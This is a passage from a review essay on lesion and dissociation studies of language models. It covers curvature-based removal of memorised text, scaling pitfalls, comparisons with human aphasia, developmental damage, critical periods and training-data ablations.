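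*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) divides language skills differently, into formal skills, which produce fluent, grammatical text, and functional skills, which include reasoning and recalling facts. The paper compares the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for formal tasks shared few components with circuits for functional tasks, as we would expect if grammar had a separate system. But the formal circuits also shared few components with one another, so their low overlap with functional circuits is not evidence of a single system for formal skills.

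The paper then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. By this measure, formal and functional skills did separate, which suggests that formal tasks may share mechanisms that aren't apparent from their lists of components. Redundancy could explain the discrepancy. If several sets of heads can do the same job, two circuits may contain different heads and still perform each other's tasks.

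### Recitation, arithmetic and logic

Researchers can also remove directions in the weights that cut across components. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove what a model uses only to recite its training text. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes. Changing the weights that store a particular passage sharply raises the loss on that passage but hardly affects anything else, so the curvature in that direction is low when averaged over many texts. Weights that many texts rely on have high average curvature.

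The method splits each weight matrix into components. Each component links one direction in the matrix's input to one direction in its output, and its curvature is approximately

curvature = λ × μ

Here μ is the average squared activity in the input direction and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the output direction. Merullo and colleagues rank the components by the product λμ and keep the highest until they reach a chosen share of the total. If the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 2 and 1, the four products are 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. To keep at least 60% of that total, they would keep the components with products 6 and 3 and delete the other two. They used this 60% threshold in three layers of OLMo-2-7B.

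| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer's source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

They checked the method on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. The classifier could learn these labels only by rote, so the researchers knew what it had memorised. The edit cut its recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. Its accuracy at giving the true labels for these pictures rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures also rose.

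The loss of arithmetic is more surprising, because calculating is not obviously recitation. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums or needs rarely used directions to calculate precisely. The pattern for facts fits their account better. Accuracy changed little on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

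This is a single dissociation, since no edit harmed logic and spared arithmetic. Arithmetic might be more fragile because one wrong digit spoils an answer. The researchers did compare edits of similar severity, measured by perplexity. Their edit raised perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, and a rival method trained to suppress memorised text raised it to 23.6. On famous quotations that the rival method had not been trained on, the model still recited 60% after the rival edit but 16% after the researchers' edit. Edits that do similar general damage can therefore affect recitation very differently. After a simpler edit that ignores curvature, the model recited 17.5% at a similar perplexity, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' method.

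### Why effects on two tasks need a common scale

The percentages in the last table may not be comparable. A model that scores 60% on a yes-or-no test and then loses the ability completely will still score about 50% by guessing, so it keeps 83% of its original score. On a test where it has to write out a number, it would keep almost nothing. One of Merullo and colleagues' comparisons largely avoids this problem because it uses two parts of the same multiple-choice test. Editing the model lowered its mathematics score from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

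Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ran into a more stubborn form of the problem when trying to separate reading from writing in language models. Some people with brain damage can write but not read, and others can read but not write. In the models, "reading" meant preferring the right form of a word to a wrong one, and "writing" meant producing the right form as the first choice:

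reading score = a − b

writing score = a − c

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the log-probabilities of the right form, the wrong form and the model's top choice. For single-token words, these definitions rule out one half of the dissociation, in which a model writes a word correctly but fails to read it, because a model whose top choice is the right form must also prefer that form to the wrong one.

Saldaña Ulloa then removed one head or layer at a time and asked whether each lesion harmed one score more than the other. To see why this is difficult to determine, suppose that the severity of the lesion alone determines both kinds of damage, and that damage to writing grows with the square of that severity. A researcher divides each kind of damage by its median to put both on the same scale.

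| Severity | Damage to reading | Damage to writing | Reading, scaled | Writing, scaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.33 | 1.78 | +0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.33 | 11.11 | +7.78 |

The last lesion seems to target writing, but it is only larger than the others. The same thing happened in GPT-2, where the largest damage to writing was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of scaling the damage. Each gave an index that mostly tracked the total damage (correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 in magnitude) and marked the largest lesions as selective.

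Comparing ranks instead of amounts removes this error. In the table, every lesion has the same rank for both kinds of damage, so the differences are all zero, as they should be. But ranks scaled from 0 to 1 cannot differ by more than 1, and among several hundred lesions, shuffled data produced differences as large as 0.96. Even a perfectly selective lesion could therefore hardly stand out from chance.

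The two scores also share the term *a*. A lesion that lowers *a* by 1 lowers both scores by 1, even if the lesion doesn't specifically affect reading or writing. Changes in *a* accounted for 96% of the variation in damage to writing and 57% of the variation in damage to reading. The two kinds of damage had been correlated in three models, but most of the correlation disappeared without the shared term. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew both the index and the claim that reading and writing fail together. The index's failure is weak evidence about whether models have separate mechanisms for reading and writing, because these scores couldn't have revealed them.

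In a strong crossover, one lesion does more harm than another on nonsense copying but less harm on translation. This compares lesions only within each task, so the tasks don't need a common scale. Stretching or shrinking either task's scale can't reverse these comparisons, but it could reverse a single dissociation, which compares amounts of damage across tasks.

### Which results survive the controls?

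Random lesions of the same size are the most common control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a careful version, which compares removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads from the same layer. This rules out the possibility that any heads at those depths would matter as much. But a random lesion usually does much less damage overall, so the comparison can show that the chosen parts are important without showing that they serve a particular task.

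Researchers need a control lesion that does as much overall damage as the targeted one. They can enlarge a random lesion until it raises perplexity, or shifts the model's predictions, by the same amount, and then compare which tasks each lesion impairs. Testing several lesion sizes also helps, because a difference between tasks at one size may vanish or reverse at another.

| Parts removed | Random lesions of equal size | Comparison at equal severity | Several lesion sizes | Other models |
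|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token- and concept-copying heads (Feucht and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Clear in two of four |
| Function-vector and induction heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Depends on model size |
| Hierarchical and linear neurons (Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) | Yes, matched by layer | Not reported | No | Selective in four of six |
| Language-selective units (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Yes | All ten |
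| Low-curvature weights (Merullo and colleagues) | Not reported | Yes, for recitation | One setting for the task comparison | Recitation also fell in a smaller model |

The double dissociation in the Llama models is the best evidence for separate mechanisms, even without random lesions. Each lesion is a control for the other, and a more severe lesion would lower both accuracy scores more, so a difference in severity can't explain the crossover. The patching experiments independently support separate mechanisms. These results don't show that the two routes share nothing, and Pythia shows that the routes aren't separate in every model.

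The finding that function-vector heads matter for learning from examples has passed more of the tests. It holds in comparisons with random lesions and over a range of lesion sizes, and it is stronger in larger models. But there is not yet an equally convincing task for which the induction heads matter more. Nonsense copying is an obvious candidate, because every token has a right answer and accuracy should not rise when a lesion makes the model worse at everything.

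## Do damaged language models fail as people with aphasia do?

Most lesion studies of language models measure how often the damaged model answers incorrectly. Since 2025, several groups have instead compared what damaged models write with the speech of people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They hope that similar failures will reveal similar ways of processing language. Some report close matches, but they found the closest ones by searching through many lesions for the best fit.

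### How clinicians classify aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short phrases, often leave out function words and word endings, and understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, use wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly.

Clinicians assign these labels with tests such as the Western Aphasia Battery, which divides patients by fluency, comprehension and repetition. *Topological inference on brain networks across subtypes of post-stroke aphasia* explains that each of the three scales has two possible results, which gives eight types. A fluency score of 4 counts as non-fluent and a score of 5 as fluent, so two very similar patients can receive different diagnoses. *Data-Driven, Visual Framework for the Characterization of Aphasias* notes that clinicians often disagree about a patient's type even when they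 use standard tests. *Graded, multidimensional intra- and intergroup variations in primary progressive aphasia* places patients along continuous dimensions, such as speech sounds, meaning and fluency, instead of sorting them into types. Many researchers therefore doubt that the types reflect real divisions in nature. A model that resembles "Broca's aphasia" resembles a loose group of patients who differ considerably from one another.

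### Early matches

Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, asked a Chinese model to describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that clinicians use to assess aphasia. They disabled the most influential 1% of weights in each of 224 parts of the model and compared the wording of its answers with that of 51 patients. The answers resembled those of patients with Broca's aphasia after lesions in 16 parts, and those of patients with Wernicke's aphasia after lesions in five. Wang and Li took the larger number to mean that Broca's aphasia is harder to reproduce, although it could equally mean that more lesions produce it. Three other lesions matched global aphasia, which severely affects all of language, but the output included random symbols such as "t-000}", so similar wording scores don't guarantee that a model sounds like a patient.

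*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) starts from the view that Broca's aphasia mainly affects grammar and Wernicke's mainly affects meaning. It proposes lesioning mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared such a model, OLMoE, with an ordinary one, OLMo. They trained copies of each on transcripts from patients with one type of aphasia and noted which experts or neurons contributed most to the learning. They then disabled up to 2% of these units and tested the models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that work in writing.

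The intact models scored 94 to 95 out of 100, just above 93.8, the cut-off for aphasia. Disabling the chosen units lowered the score more than disabling the same number of random ones. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two ended up about equally harmful.

Wang and colleagues chose the units before seeing how the damaged models would answer, so their result is harder to dismiss as luck. But the score adds up speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so it measures how severe the damage is, not which type of aphasia it resembles. A lesion that ruins comprehension and one that ruins repetition could give the same total. Most of the evidence about type is example answers. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model."

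### From a model's errors to a predicted brain lesion

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to connect damaged models to brain anatomy:

1. They used about 200 stroke patients' scans and test answers to fit formulas that predict the damage to 24 brain regions from the proportions of different errors a patient makes.
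2. They added random noise to single layers of the image-and-text model LLaVA 1.6 and gave it the same tests.
3. They put the model's error proportions into the formulas, which returned a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar.

The predicted damage resembled those five patients' lesions more than those of random patients in 67% of 1,987 picture-naming runs and 68% of 2,228 sentence-completion runs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When the model made mostly semantic errors, the predicted damage shifted towards the lower (ventral) language pathway, which supports meaning. When it made mostly sound errors, the damage shifted towards the upper (dorsal) pathway, which helps assemble speech sounds.

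Fridriksson and colleagues warn that this anatomical pattern may come from the patients' data. The same concern applies to their main result. The formulas that predict lesions from errors were fitted to a group that includes the five comparison patients. A random number generator that produced the same error percentages would be given the same predicted lesion and matched to the same five patients. The agreement therefore shows that the formulas capture something about patients, but it depends on the model only through how often the model makes each kind of error. Fridriksson and one co-author own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

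### Matching individual patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, used the same model to imitate 278 individual patients who had named 175 pictures. A response could be correct, absent or one of five kinds of error: semantic ("corn" for "peas"), formal (a real word that only sounds similar, such as "pair" for "pear"), both at once ("pencil" for "pen"), an unrelated word, or an invented one. The researchers damaged one layer at a time by changing a share of its weights:

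new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. At 1.5, the damage is heavy, with about a quarter of the affected weights changing sign. The researchers tested 4,000 settings of layer, share and noise, each with 50 seeds, for a total of 200,000 damaged models. They considered a category matched if the model's count differed from the patient's by no more than patients' own scores vary between two sittings.

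| Compared with each patient | Patients matched on at least six of seven categories |
|---|---|
| Best of all 200,000 damaged models | 97.8% |
| Best of the 4,000 models from one seed, on average | 90.9% |
| Median result across seeds for the chosen setting | 55.8% |
| Best of five random settings | 34.9% |
| Best of five made-up profiles | 25.8% |

The made-up profiles use realistic numbers for each category but combine them at random. With five attempts each, real lesions matched more patients than made-up profiles, so the model's errors combine somewhat as patients' errors do. When a match required only five categories, the advantage disappeared (62.7% against 63.4%).

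The 97.8% is much less impressive than it looks because a search that large could succeed by luck. If every patient were equally easy to match, a 25.8% success rate in five attempts would imply that a single made-up profile succeeds about 6% of the time, and a hundred of them would match nearly everyone. Real patients differ in how easy they are to match, so it would take more than a hundred, but a fair comparison would give the made-up profiles the same 200,000 attempts.

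The damaged model rarely makes formal errors, which are real words that sound like the right one. Patients who mainly make these errors make them on about 38% of pictures, while damage to the model's most susceptible layer produced them on about 8%. Four of the six patients without a good match belonged to this group. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model can produce strings that resemble the right word but rarely produces a different real word because it doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound. Fridriksson and colleagues also found few sound errors. People assemble words from speech sounds before saying them, but a model that writes tokens has no such step that damage could disrupt. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that the outputs match, which they say does not imply that the mechanisms do.

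### Scoring people and models alike

Clinical tests of aphasia rely on pictures, objects and speech, which a text-only model can't use. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025) adapts a short clinical test to written language. It tests whether a model can write a few sentences, understand words and sentences, and repeat phrases. A scorer checks each answer for 21 possible symptoms.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used this battery for a stricter test. They lesioned every layer of five models with about 1 billion weights each and scored whatever the models wrote, rather than looking for lesions that resemble a syndrome. Each lesion set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one of seven matrices to zero. Four of these matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to, and the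 value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The other three, called gate, up and down, form the feed-forward layer.

This gave 112,426 scored outputs. For comparison, they used the same method to score 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. A thousand came from people with each of five types of aphasia, and a thousand from people without it.

Attention and feed-forward lesions caused symptoms about equally often, in 57% and 59% of answers, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was small, at 3.7 percentage points, or about 8 when the lesion removed a whole matrix. The difference appeared in all five models and remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. Most dissociation studies lack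 this control for severity.

Roll and colleagues also say that attention lesions affect sounds and fluency more, but their detailed results support this less well. Only two of the eight largest differences they list, in unclear meaning and false starts, are statistically significant after correction for the number of symptoms. Both symptoms were more common after feed-forward lesions, even though false starts are a fluency problem.

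The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Lesions in the earliest layers caused most of the grammatical symptoms, such as missing function words, and lesions in the first half of the model caused most problems with meaning. Problems with sounds and fluency peaked about 60% of the way through, and lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. This order may not be general. Fridriksson and colleagues found that semantic errors peaked at about layers 8 to 20 of LLaVA's 40 layers, whereas Yang and colleagues found them mainly at layers 17 to 29 of the same model.

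The differences between people and models were much larger than those between kinds of lesion:

| Symptom | Human responses | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

These rates depend partly on experimental choices unrelated to mechanisms. Many of the lesions were mild, and harsher ones would have caused more symptoms. The models also always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops. When the researchers let one model choose at random among likely tokens and penalised repetition, gate lesions no longer caused loops.

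How symptoms combine is a better test, because a syndrome is a combination of symptoms. Speech-language pathologists annotated 306 human texts and 255 model texts. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three in the model texts. Fifty human texts fitted the rules for a classical syndrome, and no model texts did. Lighter damage to the models may explain part of this gap, since a text with few symptoms can't fit a syndrome. Even among the human texts, fewer than one in six fitted, which is consistent with clinicians' doubts about the classical syndromes.

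The syndrome count is based on expert annotation, but the percentages in the table are based on scores from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Roll and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with another model, the broad contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions remained, but the results for individual symptoms changed. The findings are also limited to small models. In a model with 7 billion weights, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

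Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia syndromes depend on how the human brain learns and processes language. If damage to any system that produces language led to Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, these models should have shown it. Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions look a little like some types of aphasia if researchers pick them for the resemblance.

### Searching for a chosen type of aphasia

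Researchers did exactly this in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), posted in October. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types grouped together, and the garbled output of broken models. They then used it to search for attention heads whose removal produces a chosen type:

1. Remove each head alone and rank the heads by how probable the classifier considers the chosen type.
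2. Remove heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Put heads back where possible, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

They tried this in seven models, with two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich) and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type). The search succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations, while Wang and Li's method, which compares wording, succeeded in two. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B still answered that it knew the story of Cinderella, but told it as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

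If such a set of heads were responsible for, say, grammar, removing it should cause grammatical problems on any topic. The researchers tested this on the other task and on new prompts, using successful lesions from 11 models. The damage was general, and the median number of correct short answers fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. But the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers.

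For each type of aphasia, the researchers also compared the heads they had found with the two tasks. The two sets overlapped in seven cases, but removing only the shared heads never produced the intended type on either task. The heads weren't specific to one type either, since the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion.

Each of these sets of heads seems to be a combination that pushes one particular answer over the classifier's threshold. That description fits the results better than the paper's, which calls the sets circuits that govern language functions. Restoring a single head's normal output while the model read the prompt usually ended the resemblance to aphasia, but 80% of the resulting answers were garbled and only 13% resembled normal speech. The resemblance is fragile partly because the search trims most lesions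 until they barely qualify.

When researchers select a lesion because its effects resemble a syndrome, they learn that the damaged model can produce such output, but not whether damage to those parts tends to produce it, because the search discards every lesion that doesn't match. Juola and Plunkett made a similar point about the unusual patients who get into journals. To learn more, researchers have to test the selected lesion on something the search didn't use. For instance, Yang and colleagues could choose a lesion that reproduces a patient's naming errors and then see whether it predicts how well the same patient repeats sentences.

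### Are similar symptoms evidence of similar mechanisms?

Shared symptoms are weak evidence that damaged models and people with aphasia fail for the same reason, because quite different causes can produce the same symptoms even within one model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also made undamaged models write like patients, using a technique called steering. The researchers recorded each model's average activations while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to one layer as the model wrote. When the difference came from transcripts of patients with Broca's aphasia, the classifier recognised Broca's aphasia in the writing of all 11 models on both tasks.

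Steering also worked better on new prompts than lesions did. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models. Steering removes nothing from the model, and the direction it adds comes from patients' transcripts, so the model is probably imitating a way of speaking. A reader could not tell from the text alone whether the model was intact or had lost 101 heads.

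A shared symptom supports a shared mechanism only if other mechanisms would rarely produce it. Almost any system that names pictures will make mistakes after mild damage and stop answering after severe damage, so these similarities are weak evidence. An unusual combination of errors is stronger evidence, especially if a proposed mechanism explains it. In the reading simulations of the 1990s, for example, attractors explained why one lesion causes both semantic and visual errors.

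Researchers could apply the same reasoning to language models by starting with components whose function they already know. For example, Llama-2-7B without its token-copying heads paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it. On the surface this resembles conduction aphasia, in which people understand fairly well but repeat poorly. They also make sound errors and often try several times to correct them. If a model without these heads paraphrased smoothly, with no such errors or attempts at correction, its trouble with repetition would probably have a different cause from theirs.

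## What do models damaged or derailed during training reveal?

Ablation damages a network that has finished learning. Researchers can also disturb the training itself, or examine training runs that went wrong by chance. Unlike ablation, these methods can show what a network needs in order to learn. But the resulting models are harder to compare with normal ones, because the fault may have changed every other part of the network.

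### The assumption of residual normality

Psychologists have often reasoned about developmental disorders as they do about strokes. Some children have trouble reading non-words, as WB did after brain damage. Coltheart and colleagues explained both cases with the dual-route model, proposing that a child may struggle to acquire one route but acquire the other at a normal rate. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, call the second half of this claim residual normality, the assumption that the rest of a system develops normally despite a selective fault.

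The assumption is reasonable for an adult who read normally before a stroke. In a child, the lexical route has developed for years alongside a faulty non-lexical route and may have changed to compensate. The child would fail to read non-words in either case, so that failure alone can't show whether the lexical route is normal.

Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, shows how the assumption of residual normality can mislead. People with the syndrome have poor spatial reasoning but score within the normal range on standard face recognition tests, so some researchers concluded that their face recognition develops normally. Later tests found that they recognised faces with a single distinctive feature better than faces that differ in the arrangement of features. People without the syndrome showed no such difference. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith point out that researchers who assume residual normality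 have little reason to investigate how people achieve a normal score.

Defenders of the assumption replied that no developmental disorder has been shown to produce a fundamentally different mental organisation. The dispute continues over Williams syndrome. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* argues that nobody has explained how a person could come to understand words such as "every" without the usual logical concepts.

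### Early and late damage to the same network

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith tested the assumption on networks that learn the past tenses of 410 regular and 90 irregular verbs. They damaged some networks before training and others afterwards.

| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | Removing 80% leaves about 90% of regular verbs correct | Removing 2.5% has the same effect |
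| Noise added to the hidden units | The network learns nothing at a noise level of 0.2 | The network still gets some verbs right at 0.7 |
| Units made to respond more abruptly | Little effect | Accuracy on irregular verbs falls from 100% to 30% |

Removing connections from a trained network destroys what they stored, whereas an untrained network only loses capacity and learns with what is left. Noise is more harmful during training because the network never gets a reliable signal to learn from, while a network that is already trained can tolerate it.

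Even when early and late damage cause roughly the same deficit, the details differ. With noise present throughout training, one set of networks got 90% of regular verbs and 69% of irregular verbs right. With stronger noise added after training, the scores were 87% for regular verbs and 79% for irregular ones.

A further simulation tested residual normality directly in a two-route network. One route connected input straight to output, and the other passed through 20 hidden units. When both were intact, the direct route came to matter more for regular verbs and the indirect route more for irregular ones, although each helped with both. When the researchers damaged one route before training, the other did not develop normally. It took over part of the damaged route's function, and performance was worse on every kind of verb.

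This result comes from one small network whose routes could easily substitute for each other. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept that residual normality can hold in other systems. For example, if one route receives only the positions of objects and the other only their colours and shapes, neither can learn the other's task.

### Can developmental disorders still be evidence?

In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced a double dissociation by giving two versions of the single-route verb network different early faults. In one version, they removed 80% of the connections before training. In the other, they left the network intact but imitated a hearing problem by deleting the regular ending from 60% of its training examples.

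| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending often inaudible | 38% | 97% |

The crossover is strong even though the same hidden units handle both kinds of verb. The network with the hearing problem had no internal damage and learned quite faithfully from faulty examples. A psychologist who saw only the scores might have looked for a broken rule system inside it. McClelland and Lupyan note that a real hearing problem would also affect some irregular verbs, so the contrast in children should be less extreme.

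In *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Edouard Machery defends the use of developmental disorders as evidence. He answers the objection that brains can reorganise by arguing that this ability shows how robust development is. If a nearly normal mind can develop in an abnormal brain, early injuries don't always produce a very different mental organisation. He adds that functions that develop in unusual brain areas typically process information in their own way.

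That concession weakens the defence. A robust ability may survive because the system's parts have divided the work differently, as they did in the two-route network. If so, its survival is weak evidence of how a normal system divides the work.

### Blurred images and critical periods

Children born with cataracts may never see normally if surgeons remove the cataracts too late. In biology, a critical period is the time when such deprivation does lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for one in networks that classify small photographs. They shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp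 images.

Networks that saw blurred images for longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with normally trained networks, and some made as many as three times the errors. Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and a later start did little or no harm.

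Other disturbances showed that the content of early training matters. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels left no lasting deficit. Replacing the images with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because the network learns from it that photographs have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise.

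They then looked for a sign of the critical period in networks that had never seen a blurred image. They measured how strongly small changes in the weights would alter the network's predictions, using a quantity called the trace of the Fisher information:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y given x)‖²

Here p(y given x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The average is over the training images and over labels sampled from the network's own predictions. In normal training this quantity rose quickly, then fell once accuracy began to level off. A network's sensitivity to blur followed much the same curve. This is only a correlation, but it links the disturbed runs to a quantity that can be measured in a normal one.

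Training on blurred images also changed which layers had the most influential connections. After normal training, these were the middle layers. After a long period of blur, the top layer dominated, and switching to sharp images no longer changed this. If the switch came early, influence moved back to the middle layers.

The researchers found critical periods in several types of network and with a constant learning rate, so the effect doesn't depend on weight adjustments getting smaller over time. The networks have none of the chemical changes that biologists use to explain critical periods in animals, so a critical period can occur without them. Those changes may still matter in animals.

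### Suppressing attention to grammar

Blurring affects everything a network learns, but in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) disturbed a specific attention pattern in BERT. Some of the model's attention heads attend mainly from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. In normal training, this pattern appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's scores on a grammar test began to rise soon afterwards.

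The order of events suggests that the attention pattern makes the grammar possible, but both could also result from something else. To find out, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ discourages this attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. Guessing scores 0.50 on the grammar test. The last column is an average over several language-understanding tasks.

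| Attention to related words | Ordinary loss | Grammar | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. Their results support a weaker claim, since models that never developed the pattern still scored well above chance, and the researchers accept that these models handled some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty may also have hurt performance by removing more than grammatical information, because grammatically related words are often the most informative ones for predicting a missing word.

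The last row suggests that the pattern also competes with something useful. When the researchers discouraged the pattern with a penalty, the model developed a different strategy at around 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty before then made the pattern appear sooner and more strongly. It also improved overall performance, but that advantage faded with longer training. When they lifted the penalty much later, the pattern never emerged in its usual abrupt way. The worst models came from lifting it while the other strategy was forming.

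### Holding part of a circuit in place

Induction heads also appear suddenly in training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated why in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They trained small two-layer models on a task that requires copying from the prompt. The model sees two pictures with randomly chosen labels, then one of the pictures again, and has to give that picture's label. The loss stays flat for a long time, then drops sharply.

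One possible reason is that the circuit has several parts, each of which is useless without the others. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to learn a product. In a simplified version with three numbers, the loss is

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

and training changes *a* at a rate proportional to

bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the rate for *a* starts at about 0.01, because *a* has little effect while *b* and *c* are small. As the numbers grow, each makes the others grow faster, and the loss drops suddenly. If a researcher fixes *b* and *c* at 1, the rate for *a* starts at 0.9, and the loss falls smoothly from the beginning.

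Singh and colleagues used a similar method, which they call clamping, on the real circuit. They set some of its activations to the values a perfect version would produce, then trained the rest. With a perfect first layer, which gives each position information about the previous token, the sudden drop in loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they also supplied the ability to find the matching picture, the model only had to learn to copy the label, and the loss fell smoothly with no sudden drop. In this way they identified passing on the previous token, matching and copying as three interacting parts of the circuit. Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy.

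The clamped parts also helped explain normal training. Training on more kinds of picture or more labels delayed the drop. In the clamped models, more kinds of picture slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. This is good evidence that clamping isolated parts that also matter in unclamped models. But it comes from very small models trained on an artificial task, and larger models may build the circuit differently.

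### Removing sentences from the training text

Researchers can also remove something from a model's training data instead of altering its network. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where English unusually puts "a" before a plural. They trained models on about 100 million words, in which they found 2,448 such phrases. They then removed all of these phrases, repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of text the same, and trained new models.

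To pass a test item, a model had to give the correct phrase a higher score than each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on the full text passed about 70%, and models trained on text without the construction still passed 47%. Simple models that only count short word sequences passed none.

The models must therefore have learned about the construction from something else in the text. Misra and Mahowald suspected related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single quantity. Removing these as well made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of other text had much less effect, so the loss of data alone doesn't explain the result.

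Their search may have missed some examples of the construction. To check whether a few missed examples could explain the 47%, they replaced 300 of the original phrases with scrambled versions, such as "five beautiful a days", and tested whether the models learned the scrambled order from so few examples. The conclusions did not change. The experiment shows that models can learn this construction without seeing it, though direct examples clearly help.

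### Removing a part and retraining without it

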